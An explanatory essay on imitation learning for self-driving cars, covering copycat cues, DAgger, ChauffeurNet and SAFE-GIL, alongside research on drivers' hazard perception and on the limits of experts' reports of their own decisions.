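Drivers mostly continue what they were doing, so an imitation learner can learn to predict their next action from the car's own recent motion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In the example of the parked van, the approach takes three seconds, or 30 frames. If the driver starts easing off in one frame and keeps slowing for the rest, the rule "do whatever you did a tenth of a second ago" is right in 29 frames out of 30. It is wrong only in the frame where the driver first responds to the van. A learner that follows this rule at a steady 30 mph never slows, because it keeps repeating its recent motion.

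More ordinary driving would not correct this, because the rule would be just as accurate on the new data. Open-loop testing, which checks predictions against recorded driving, would miss it too. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that confused learners do well on open-loop tests but badly on closed-loop tests, where they control the system themselves.

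Researchers have found ways to identify the true cue, but these methods need more than recordings. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by running the network with different subsets and comparing total rewards, or by asking the expert what to do where the subsets lead to different actions. On two simpler control tasks, the first approach found the correct inputs within tens of runs. With a car, some subsets would leave out pedestrians, so researchers would have to run these trials in a simulator. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the state in which each demonstration begins and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert.

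### When the expert hears the children

Sometimes the learner's inputs don't include the cue that the expert responds to. Suppose the driver hears children behind one van in ten and slows only for those, while the learner has a camera but no microphone, so every van looks the same to it. The best policy under the logarithmic loss slows for a random tenth of vans, so it holds 30 mph past 90% of the vans with children behind them. A learner that predicts a single speed and minimises squared error would slow by 0.6 mph for every van, a tenth of the driver's 6 mph reduction.

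The learner's own speed can make this worse. In the driver's log, a car that has already slowed to 28 mph is good evidence that the driver heard children, so the learner is right to predict further slowing. When the learner drives, its speed is no longer evidence of that. If its speed happens to dip to 28 mph, it slows further even if the pavement is empty, and if it stays at 30 mph, it carries on even if children are there. More demonstrations would only strengthen this association.

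An expert's extra information does no harm if the learner can infer it from its own inputs. A program that steers an aircraft using its exact position can teach a learner that has only a camera, as long as the image shows where the runway is. But no image of the van shows what the driver heard. To teach a policy the learner can use, the expert would have to drive without the sound, and therefore slow down for every van that might hide someone.

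### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The classic way to fill gaps in the demonstrations is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced alongside their kart and Mario experiments. The learner first trains on ordinary expert demonstrations. It then drives, and for each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. The learner retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

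With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Mario learned to get past obstacles from close up. The method also weakens misleading cues. If the learner is holding 30 mph near the van and the expert's answer is "slow down", the previous action no longer predicts the right one. However, De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers on one simple control task and tens of thousands on another to match their own method, which used far fewer.

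DAgger improves the learner only in states the learner visits. Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which one state would reveal which of two possible experts the learner is copying, but nothing leads the expert or a learner trained with DAgger to go there. An algorithm that deliberately visits the state solves the problem almost immediately. The example is artificial, but something similar could happen on the road if the expert and learner both always avoid the same place.

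Having an expert label every state is also laborious, and later methods reduced the work. *DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar and Rana, 2026) describes several descendants of DAgger. Some call the expert only when the learner seems uncertain or is about to do something risky. Others let a human supervisor decide when to take over, and record the supervisor's actions as a new demonstration. Some training methods then give these corrections extra weight. For cars, an advantage of takeovers is that the person drives instead of having to guess the right steering angle for a still image.

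### Simulated accidents from safe drives

Another approach is to alter recordings of safe driving. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this in *ChauffeurNet* at Waymo, the self-driving car company. Even with about 60 days of continuous human driving to learn from, a model that only imitated it would hit a car parked on a narrow street or get stuck behind it.

ChauffeurNet's input is a map-like view from above, with other road users as boxes, so it is easy to move the car within a recorded scene. Bansal and colleagues shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new position, to the original end. The model could learn from this curve how to get back on course. Bansal and colleagues also kept the curves that hit other vehicles or left the road.

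They then added penalties for bad outcomes. The collision penalty is

$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

The view is $W$ by $H$ pixels. $B(x,y)$ is the model's probability that its car will cover a pixel at some future moment, and $O(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel at that moment and 0 otherwise. If the model puts the chance of covering a pixel of the parked car at 30%, that pixel adds 0.3 to the sum. On ordinary recordings this penalty soon becomes useless, because the model learns to stay near the human's path, which never hits anything, but the altered paths keep producing collisions to penalise. To keep the model from simply copying the bad paths, Bansal and colleagues gave altered examples a tenth of the normal weight, and in the final version they switched off imitation for a random half of all examples.

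In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the final model collided in 10%, while the simpler versions collided about half the time. Some encounters began at such high speed that even a perfect driver might have crashed. When started off-centre on a bend, the final model always recovered and the plain imitator never did. Yet the plain imitator predicted recorded human driving more accurately.

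Bansal and colleagues also noticed that a model could learn to rely on a misleading cue, stopping at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down. To prevent this, they hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples. In later tests, the model stopped when the sign was there and kept driving when they removed it.

ChauffeurNet is several generations old, and newer driving models train against bad paths that researchers choose more deliberately. But they still have the same limit as ChauffeurNet, whose penalty only covers overlap with things in the recording. Moving the car half a metre towards a parked van makes it hit the van, but doesn't add a child who might step out from behind it.

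### Pushing the expert towards the obstacle

Random pushes rarely lead to danger, so *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) calculates the most dangerous push and applies it while the expert is in control. The expert has to recover, which gives the learner examples of how to do it.

The method needs to know the failure set, such as all positions inside an obstacle, and roughly how the robot moves. It first computes a safety value for every state:

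$$V^*(x_0) = \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; l(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's state at time $t$, and $l$ measures clearance, which is zero or negative inside the failure set. The controls $u$ keep the robot as far from failure as possible, while the disturbance $d$ pushes it as close as possible. $V^*$ is therefore the smallest clearance the robot will have if it steers as well as it can against the worst disturbance. States where $V^*$ is zero or below form the backward reachable tube.

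At each moment, the method picks the push that makes $V^*$ fall fastest. In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot moved at a constant 1 metre per second and could only change its heading $\theta$. For this robot the rule reduces to

$$d^* = -\bar d \;\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial V^*}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

If turning left would make the robot safer, the method pushes it to the right with the full strength allowed, $\bar d$. The method draws $\bar d$ at random at every step, from zero up to a chosen maximum, so that the expert faces both mild and strong pushes.

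Suppose the expert steers left at 0.2 radians per second to pass an obstacle, and the push is 0.5 to the right. The robot turns right at 0.3, towards the obstacle. The dataset records the expert's 0.2 to the left, not the robot's actual turn. A moment later the robot is closer to the obstacle, so the expert steers left at perhaps 0.8, and the dataset records that too. The learner gets examples of how the expert responds to a push without copying the push itself.

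This targets the errors that matter most. If the learner later makes a steering error no larger than the pushes, it should end up in a situation the expert has already shown how to handle. Ciftci and colleagues also tried several kinds of random pushes on the wheeled robot, but these did not make it safer.

The maximum push was varied in two simulations. In the second, an aircraft had to taxi along a runway using only a camera on its wing, after learning from a program that knew its exact position.

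| Task | Maximum push, as a share of full steering | Runs that failed | Cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot avoiding obstacles | 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| | 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| | 60% | 7% | 3,156 |
| Aircraft staying on the runway | 10% | 66% | 9.5 |
| | 30% | 63% | 12.6 |
| | 50% | 11% | 14.1 |

The aircraft is penalised for its average squared distance from the centre line, and the robot for a combination of things such as distance from the goal and steering effort. Stronger pushes made both learners safer but somewhat worse at the task, since more of their data came from emergencies. Ciftci and colleagues warn that pushes can also be too strong for the expert to recover from.

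Ciftci and colleagues then tested SAFE-GIL on a small real drone. A person flew it between obstacles with a game controller, sometimes with the computed pushes and sometimes without. They trained the SAFE-GIL learner on the flights with pushes and an ordinary learner on the flights without, then flew each learner five times through each of four obstacle arrangements, two of them new. The ordinary learner crashed in 11 of its 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL learner in none. The difference is large, but 20 flights without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

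A safety filter, which overrides the learner when it gets too close to failure, was less reliable than SAFE-GIL. In one arrangement, the ordinary learner with a filter still crashed in 40% of flights because the filter's model assumed the drone could tilt instantly. SAFE-GIL used the same simplified model, but only to choose the pushes during training, where small inaccuracies mattered less.

### A late correction teaches recovery

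Khanal and colleagues argue that when an expert starts demonstrating only after a warning signal, the demonstration may show the learner how to recover from a mistake whose effects have already built up, but not how to avoid the mistake.

Suppose a supervisor is watching a learner pass the van at 30 mph, and a child steps out 20 metres ahead. At that speed the car can't stop in time, so the supervisor takes over too late. The new demonstration shows hard braking for a child in plain view. That is worth learning, but the driver in the original log avoided the emergency by easing off two or three seconds earlier, when no child was in sight. To demonstrate easing off early, the supervisor would have to take over before anything had gone wrong.

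DISEIL tries to choose better starting positions for demonstrations. After the learner practises, the method marks the moment in each failed run when the learner's loss first stays high for several steps. It groups similar failures and selects one of the largest groups. Language models then write a request for a demonstration from a specific starting position, and a program checks that the robot can reach this position and that the learner can't already do the task from there.

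Khanal and colleagues compared DISEIL with other methods from the DAgger family on five simulated tasks. Each method could request 20 demonstrations. These are the success rates for learners that used camera images.

| Task | Before the new demonstrations | Best other method | DISEIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a small grid with obstacles | 47.0% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 43.3% | 89.0% | 92.6% |
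| Lift an object | 66.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Wipe a surface | 45.2% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| Open a door | 43.1% | 84.2% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement in these tests came from asking for corrections at all, and DISEIL added at most 4.4 percentage points. An early breakdown suggests that grouping the failures accounts for most of that gain. The experiments measured task success and did not directly compare teaching prevention with teaching recovery, so Khanal and colleagues' argument about late corrections is plausible but untested.

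DISEIL also needs a failed run. If a learner confidently holds 30 mph past a hundred vans and no child is behind any of them, it completes every trip, so there is no failure for DISEIL to mark.

### Who goes near the danger?

A fall in the kart game does no harm because the game puts the kart back on the track, but a real driver can't safely demonstrate how to recover from a skid towards a crowd. De Haan and colleagues note that it may be impossible to put a human expert into the dangerous driving situations that a half-trained learner gets into. ChauffeurNet avoided the risk by altering recordings, and SAFE-GIL's only physical test used a small drone. Ciftci and colleagues suggest using a safety filter during demonstrations to catch anything the expert can't handle.

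*Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) uses successful demonstrations to help a lost learner get back to a familiar state. A taxi that strays from its route to one passenger, for example, can reuse a path from a trip with a different passenger. No one has to approach a danger to provide these demonstrations, but the learner can't tell from them which unfamiliar states are dangerous.

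Recordings of failures are another option, but they don't show what the expert would have done where things went wrong. Wang and colleagues found that simply mixing collisions into the training data of a reinforcement-learning method did not help. The robot collided in 14.8% of runs with the mixed data and 12.3% without it, a difference within the variation between training runs.

Even if practice near danger took no effort and did no harm, it would not reveal every hazard, because a push can only expose hazards that are already in the scene. If SAFE-GIL's failure set contains the van, the method pushes the car towards the van, the expert steers away, and the learner gets better at avoiding vans. The method could teach the learner about the child only if somebody added the space behind the van to the failure set, as a place where a person might be.

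A simulator could put a child behind the van on some trips and let the child run out. But the simulated expert would need the same limited view as the learner, so that it slows down because the van might be hiding a child, not because it can see one.

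## What do experienced drivers notice that novices miss?

If experienced drivers slow down near a parked van, it is because of what might be behind it, which they can't see any more than novices can. Researchers have been trying to measure hazard perception since the 1960s. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, defines it as the ability to anticipate, identify and react to dangerous situations on the road.

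They list eight components, which can be condensed into five steps. The driver searches the road, including places where something could emerge, and notices that the van matters. The driver then predicts that a child could run out, judges how likely and how serious that would be, and chooses a response, such as slowing to 24 mph.

A novice may hold 30 mph because they never look at the van, because they look at it but think of no danger, or because they think of the child but consider the risk too small to slow down for. The car's log would be the same in all three cases, so researchers need other ways to tell them apart.

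### Pressing a button or predicting what happens next

In the most common test, people watch videos filmed from a driver's seat and press a button as soon as they spot a hazard. Learners in the UK have had to pass such a test since November 2002. Each hazard has a scoring window, and a press earns five points at the start of the window, falling to one at the end. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (Helman, Weekley and Marino, 2025) describes a clip in which an emergency vehicle approaches a narrow bridge. The window opens when the vehicle's blue lights and the bridge are just visible, and closes when the vehicle is at the bridge and plainly in the way.

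A late press is hard to interpret because the viewer may have seen the hazard late, taken a long time to judge it, or seen it early and waited for more proof. An early press may be a reaction to something else on the screen. A very good driver might also press before the scoring window opens and score nothing, although Raftery and Wundersitz report that researchers who looked for this problem found no effect on their results. Some versions of the test ask people to click on the hazard itself, but aiming the mouse adds another delay.

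The main alternative is the hazard prediction test, in which the video cuts to black just before the hazard develops and the viewer says what happens next. In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (2016), Crundall argues that this isolates prediction, since viewers don't have to decide whether the event is dangerous enough to deserve a response. The black screen is essential. When earlier researchers left the last frame on display, novices did as well as experienced drivers, presumably because they had time to search it for clues.

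The timing of the cut also affects how well viewers predict hazards. Ventsislavova and Crundall (2018), in *The hazard prediction test*, cut the same 15 clips at three different points. Viewers predicted 72.3% of hazards correctly when the clip ended just as the hazard began, 50.7% when it ended about 0.6 seconds earlier, and 28.6% when it ended about 1.2 seconds earlier, the time a car takes to cover 16 metres at 30 mph.

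Neither test has proved clearly better at distinguishing experienced drivers from novices. Raftery and Wundersitz found two studies that compared the tests using the same material. In one, which used clips from Spain, China and the UK, only the prediction test distinguished the two groups. In the other, which used a ten-minute computer-generated drive, both tests distinguished them, and the difference between the groups was larger on the button test.

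Both kinds of test measure how early people recognise an event that is about to happen, so they provide only indirect evidence about dangers that never materialise. In an example from official UK guidance, which Crundall quotes, pressing the button for a parked car earns no marks until its indicator starts to flash. A viewer who pressed for every van with nobody behind it would likewise earn nothing. Ventsislavova and Crundall also used a clip of a pedestrian only if the pedestrian stepped into the road.

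### How big is the difference?

Experienced drivers usually do better, but how much better varies widely. The table includes results from the three studies above and two others. Isler, Starkey and Williamson, in *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers*, asked people in New Zealand to click when they saw a hazard and name it aloud, while using the mouse to keep a moving dot inside a square to simulate steering. Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues (2020), in *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, showed men in a brain scanner clips of traffic in and around Tehran.

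| Task | Novices | Experienced drivers | Novices' result | Experienced drivers' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name hazards while tracking a dot | 24 | 8 | 75.2% of hazards | 87.5% of hazards |
| Press a button, UK computer-generated clips | 73 | 105 | 48.3 out of 100 | 55.6 out of 100 |
| Press a button in a brain scanner | 15 | 16 | 3.58 seconds | 1.32 seconds |
| Predict what happens next (Crundall's first experiment) | 15 | 15 | 54.1% correct | 77.8% correct |
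| Predict what happens next (Crundall's second experiment) | 21 | 21 | 69.5% correct | 79.9% correct |
| Predict what happens next, with mirrors in view | 31 | 30 | 45.6% correct | 54.9% correct |

The UK comparison is the largest of these. Its novices were learners, 92% of whom had driven for less than 20 hours, and its experienced drivers had held a licence for 22 years on average. The two groups responded to almost the same share of hazards, 84% and 86%, so they differed mainly in how quickly they responded. The score is the percentage of the response window that remains when the viewer presses. If a window lasted four seconds, the difference of 7.3 points would be about 0.3 seconds, or 4 metres at 30 mph. Experienced drivers did better on 16 of the 18 hazards, and learners on the other two. Helman and colleagues suggest that learners may have recognised one of those from their training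 materials, but have no explanation for the other.

The gap in the brain-scanner study is far larger, at 2.26 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 30 metres. Novices also missed 39.67% of hazards, compared with 11.42% for experienced drivers. But the experienced men were about 19 years older on average, so age could account for some of the difference. The statistical test also has 68 degrees of freedom, which suggests it compared two sets of 35 clips rather than 31 drivers. If so, it shows that the difference between these particular men was consistent across clips, but it is much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

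Experience alone doesn't explain the size of the gaps either. In Crundall's first experiment, all the participants were undergraduates. The experienced group had been driving for an average of 3.7 years since passing their test and the novices for 2.1, yet the groups were 24 percentage points apart. In his second experiment, the averages were 6.4 and 1.8 years, but the gap was only 10 points. The groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

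Several studies have found no difference in hazard perception between novice and experienced drivers. One of these, by Sagberg and Bjørnskau, included 130 novices but only 28 experienced drivers. Definitions also vary. Raftery and Wundersitz found that some "novices" had been driving for up to eight years, while some "experienced" drivers had been driving for only one. Helman and colleagues describe another study in which experienced motorcyclists responded later than novices unless they had taken advanced training. Most studies still find that experienced drivers perceive hazards better, but years on the road are a poor guide to how well a particular person perceives them.

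### Why do novices respond later?

One explanation is that novices look in the wrong places. Crundall and others had earlier found that experienced drivers were more likely to look at precursors, his term for the visible clues to a coming hazard, and were quicker to look at the hazard itself. The contrast between the black screen and the frozen frame fits this explanation, because novices can often work out what is about to happen when they have time to examine the picture. In a moving scene, they may have been looking elsewhere.

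If so, experience should matter most when a hazard is hidden and only the surroundings hint at it, as with a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. Crundall found that such hazards separated novices from experienced drivers better than hazards signalled by a road user's behaviour, such as a car driving erratically. But Sun and Hua (2019), in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, tested 40 novices and 35 experienced drivers in China and found that experience made slightly more difference for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones.

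In another study, *The development of hazard perception*, Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 inexperienced and 20 experienced drivers. They separately measured the time until a driver first looked at the hazard and the time from that look to the response. The inexperienced drivers looked at the hazard as quickly as the experienced ones but then took longer to respond. However, the scenes were still pictures with the hazard present from the start, so drivers could find it without having watched the right gap between parked cars a second earlier.

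Novices who see a hazard but respond late may consider it less threatening than experienced drivers do. Sun and Hua's novices gave lower risk ratings when they watched the clips again after the test. For hidden hazards, drivers who gave higher ratings tended to respond faster, but the ratings explained only 3.2% of the variation in response times, compared with 17.8% for driving experience. For hazards in plain view, the ratings didn't predict response times.

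Ventsislavova and Crundall found no such difference in ratings in their first experiment. In their second, learners gave the highest ratings and the most experienced drivers gave the lowest. The results may disagree with Sun and Hua's because Ventsislavova and Crundall's participants rated an event that the black screen had mostly hidden, while Sun and Hua's rated one they had just watched.

Novices may instead perceive as much danger as experienced drivers do but wait for more of it before they respond. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide from uncertain impressions, separates the threshold for responding from the ability to tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones. In a simple version, each clip gives the driver an impression of danger, and the driver presses the button if it exceeds the threshold. Suppose the impressions follow a bell curve with a standard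 deviation of 1, and harmless clips average 0.

| Driver | Average impression of dangerous clips | Threshold | Presses for dangerous clips | Presses for harmless clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced driver | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Novice who is worse at telling clips apart | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Novice who waits for more danger | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |

Two novices can each miss half the dangerous clips for different reasons. To find out why a novice misses them, researchers need to know how often that person responds to harmless clips, which a test that only times responses to real hazards doesn't measure.

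Wallis and Horswill applied a version of this theory that treats danger as a matter of degree. According to Isler and colleagues, they found that novices could tell more hazardous scenes from less hazardous ones as well as experienced drivers could, but were less willing to respond. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* found instead that the ability to tell hazards apart differed with experience among 143 participants who took a multiple-choice prediction test. Such a test depends heavily on looking in the right place before the screen goes black, so the two studies may have measured different steps of the process.

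No single explanation accounts for all of this. A high threshold for calling something dangerous can't easily explain why novices are worse at predicting what happens next, because that task doesn't ask them to judge danger. Looking in the wrong places can't explain why a novice responds slowly to a hazard they have already looked at. Novices probably have both problems, to degrees that vary with the hazard and the person.

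Isler and colleagues suggest that novices may also prioritize steering over looking for hazards. In their experiment, young drivers named fewer hazards than experienced drivers but were better at tracking a dot. After a short course of commentary training, the young drivers named as many hazards as the experienced drivers, so they could learn the skill despite their inexperience.

Why a novice misses a hazard matters for teaching. A record of where experts look could help a novice who looks in the wrong places, but it would help less if the novice already looks at the van and sees no reason to slow down.

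### Experienced drivers still have to pay attention

With practice, people can change gear while thinking about something else. *The role of automaticity in driving* (McKenna and Farrand, 1999) tested whether hazard perception becomes automatic in the same way. Eighteen novices with less than three years' experience and 18 drivers with more than ten took a button-press test twice, once on its own and once while producing letters in random order.

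The second task interfered with hazard perception in both groups, and more so among experienced drivers. Later accounts differ on how far the experienced drivers' performance fell. Crundall says they dropped to the novices' level, while Isler and colleagues say they could fall well below it. Either way, the result suggests that hazard perception takes effort even after ten years of driving, since a second task should have made little difference if it were automatic.

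Crundall questions how much of the skill this applies to. Pressing the button also involves judging the danger and deciding to respond, and the second task may have disrupted those steps rather than prediction. Producing random sequences may also affect where people look, which would most harm drivers with good scanning habits. In his own first experiment, he varied the length of the clips instead. Novices predicted less accurately in the longest clips, which averaged 44 seconds, than in clips of about 24 seconds, while experienced drivers did about equally well in both. This suggests that prediction takes less effort with experience, but the evidence is weak because the overall test for a difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

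The brain scans seem to support McKenna and Farrand. Experienced drivers had more activity than novices in several regions associated with vision and attention, and Gharib and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort. But more activity in a region doesn't show that the task was harder, and the age difference also complicates this comparison.

An expert's skill may vary from one trip to the next, which matters to anyone collecting demonstrations. A driver with 20 years of experience who is deep in conversation may drive past the van much as a novice would, and the collector would still log the trip as an expert's.

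### How much of this shows on the road?

A system that learns from driving logs can only copy hazard perception that changes how people drive. The most direct evidence that hazard perception does change driving comes from an earlier riding-simulator experiment described in *A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard Anticipation* (Tagliabue, Gianfranchi and Sarlo, 2017). Experienced motorcyclists slowed down more than first-time riders near places where hazards might occur. The first-time riders had more accidents, which the experimenters attributed to less awareness of coming danger rather than higher speed.

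Drivers with better hazard perception don't always drive more slowly. In *The Role of Hazard Perception in Speed Choice*, Cantwell (2021) found that experienced drivers perceived more hazards than novices but chose higher speeds. In a later experiment, people who were slower to perceive hazards chose higher speeds. Experienced drivers may drive faster for other reasons, such as confidence, which would hide the effect of their better hazard perception when their speeds are compared with novices'.

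The evidence from braking is clearer. Hill, Horswill and colleagues (2019), in *Computer-based hazard perception test scores*, put dashcams in young drivers' own cars and counted heavy braking during everyday driving, adjusting for distance driven. Drivers who braked heavily more often responded more slowly on a hazard perception test. Botzer and others found a similar relationship among 33 students whose phones recorded their driving for six weeks. This is probably because people who notice a hazard late have to brake harder. Raftery and Wundersitz add that some people may brake hard because they drive fast, and that hard braking is sometimes the right response.

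This is a problem for an imitation learner because the drivers who perceive hazards best tend to change speed gently, which is easy to confuse with ordinary variation in the log. Emergency stops, the most conspicuous responses to danger, are more common among drivers who noticed it late.

The link to crashes is weaker but fairly consistent. Raftery and Wundersitz consider a New South Wales study by Boufous and others the best evidence, because it used official records of both test results and crashes. Boufous and others followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24. Those who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash over the following year as those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). The figure was 2.5 among men, and there was no increase among women. The calculation allowed for background, learning experience and behaviour,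 but poor hazard perception may not explain all the extra crashes, since people may also fail repeatedly because they struggle with the language of the test or take more risks.

In Queensland, Horswill and others found that each additional second of response time was associated with a 21% higher risk of crashing in the next 12 months. The drivers were volunteers who reported their own scores and crashes. In California, however, Thomas and others found no correlation between new drivers' test scores and the crashes that police recorded over the following year.

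Estimates of the benefit of the UK's hazard perception test also vary. Wells and others surveyed thousands of new drivers who had qualified before or after it was introduced. Raftery and Wundersitz report that drivers who took the test had 3% fewer crashes, excluding low-speed manoeuvres and crashes for which the driver accepted no blame. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* reports that the test reduced crashes on public roads by 11.3% and prevented nearly 10,000 accidents a year. The lower bound of the confidence interval for the 11.3% figure is 0.3%, so the true reduction could be close to zero. Even a real reduction wouldn't show that the test improved hazard perception, because it also keeps weaker drivers under supervision for longer when they fail.

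Crashes are rare, and many have little to do with hazard perception, such as when a driver is hit from behind while stopped. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that the number of crashes a driver avoids would measure the skill better, but no official database records avoided crashes.

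## Do experts weigh and reject options, and can they report them?

When a driving log leaves out the options a driver rejected, asking the driver can recover them only if the driver thought of, say, holding 30 mph past the van, ruled it out and remembers doing so. Research on experts under time pressure suggests that they seldom compare options. They can still tell an interviewer a good deal about danger if asked about specific moments, but their accounts have large gaps and sometimes give the wrong reasons.

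### Knowing what not to do

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in *Negative Expertise* (1994) that much of what experts know is what not to do. Programs of the time stored a specialist's knowledge almost entirely as rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". Minsky thought they also needed rules like "if you are close to a precipice, don't walk towards it". He saw that such rules would be hard to collect, because knowledge of what not to do "never appears in behavior". He also thought asking experts would not help much, because he believed the mental processes that suppress bad ideas work outside consciousness.

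People can avoid a bad action by thinking of it and rejecting it, or by never thinking of it. Minsky's example of the second is someone leaving a room who doesn't consider jumping out of the window. He thought that never thinking of bad ideas was more efficient than generating and discarding them, and that good problem-solvers stand out for making few useless attempts. A driver who never thought of going 30 mph has no memory of rejecting it.

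The essay contains no experiments. "Never" is also too strong, because inverse constraint learning can recover some prohibitions from behaviour when the expert gives something up to obey them. Minsky himself acknowledged that outsiders can sometimes notice what a person avoids.

### Fire officers rarely compare options

Better evidence comes from the fire service. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires. They chose challenging or unusual incidents and identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else.

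| How the officer decided | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action | 127 | 81% |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 12% |
| Devised an option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week while officers from several departments conferred. In the other incidents, officers compared options at only 10 of 134 decision points. They made 78% of all the decisions in under a minute.

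Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In this model, an officer considers options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. The officer recognises a situation as typical, which brings to mind suitable goals, cues to watch, what should happen next and a usual course of action. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out that action. If it seems likely to work, the officer goes ahead. If not, the officer adjusts it or moves on to the next action that comes to mind.

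Sometimes this process does produce rejected options. In one incident, a woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. The officer in charge imagined fitting the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and turning her over would have endangered her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, failed to think of a simple way to use it differently, and chose a ladder belt. He decided in less than a minute and could describe each step afterwards. But he never thought of tying a rope to her wrists, and later realised he should have done so. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below.

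An expert may also know why an option is dangerous without ever considering it. At a house fire, an officer sent his crew inside with a hose. They could have broken the back windows and sprayed water in from there, perhaps sooner, but he hadn't thought of this. When the interviewers raised it, he explained that water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house.

The interviewers often had to raise options like this, for example by asking what a novice might be foolish enough to do, because the officers rarely felt that they had made a decision. So the 156 decision points are partly the researchers' construction, and Klein and colleagues did not formally measure whether different people would classify them the same way. The officers were also working from memory, in four cases more than five years after the event. But the interviewers looked first for deliberate comparisons,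 and accepted other descriptions only when they couldn't find any. They had also picked hard incidents, where comparisons should be most common. Passing a parked van is far more routine, so drivers probably compare options even less often.

A driver can't write down an option that never occurred to them, but the danger may still affect how they drive. They may habitually slow down on streets full of parked vehicles, glance at the gap in front of a van, or keep half a metre more distance than they need.

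Such habits can work even when the expert doesn't know what the danger is. In another of the incidents, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed within a minute, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch between what he noticed and how such fires usually behave. If someone had asked him on his way out what he was avoiding, he could not have told them about the fire below.

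### How much experts leave out

Experts may forget to mention even things they know consciously. Researchers have measured this with cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, judge and decide as they work. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts at the University of Southern California taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a full list of steps, compiled partly from interviews with three other surgeons.

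| Type of step | Steps on the full list | Average number omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Action | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The teachers explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. In later interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting, still omitting about a third.

The percentages are rough because they come from only three teachers and five decision steps. They may also be too low, because the full list came largely from what surgeons could say. Knowledge that none of them could put into words would probably not be on the list, so nobody could count it as missing.

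Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that experts in various fields often leave out their judgements, analysis and decisions when they describe a procedure. A log of actions also lacks these, so an expert's unprompted account may have the same gaps.

Experts can also misreport how they solved a problem. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, studied researchers with different amounts of expertise as they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations of how they had solved the problems were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more frequent where the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as assessing the situation or building a mental model of it. Recognising that a van could hide a child is a kind of situation assessment, so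 experts' reports of it may be inaccurate too.

### Going over one incident several times

Klein's interviews grew into the critical decision method, which aims to recover more of what experts leave out. The interviewer picks a difficult incident and goes through it with the expert several times. The expert first tells the story without interruption. They then put the events on a timeline, and the interviewer returns to each decision point to ask what the expert saw and heard, what they expected to happen, what they were trying to achieve and what else they could have done. Finally, the interviewer asks whether the expert would have acted differently if one of the cues had been missing, and what a novice might have overlooked or done wrong.

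In the van example, the driver might answer that last question with "a learner would have carried on at 30". This is useful training material because it links a dangerous action to a particular scene. But the driver produced this counterfactual in the interview, so it would be a mistake to record it as something the driver had considered on the road.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used this method to interview 22 nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could recognise life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests confirmed them. From the interviews, the researchers identified the cues the nurses relied on, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing literature.

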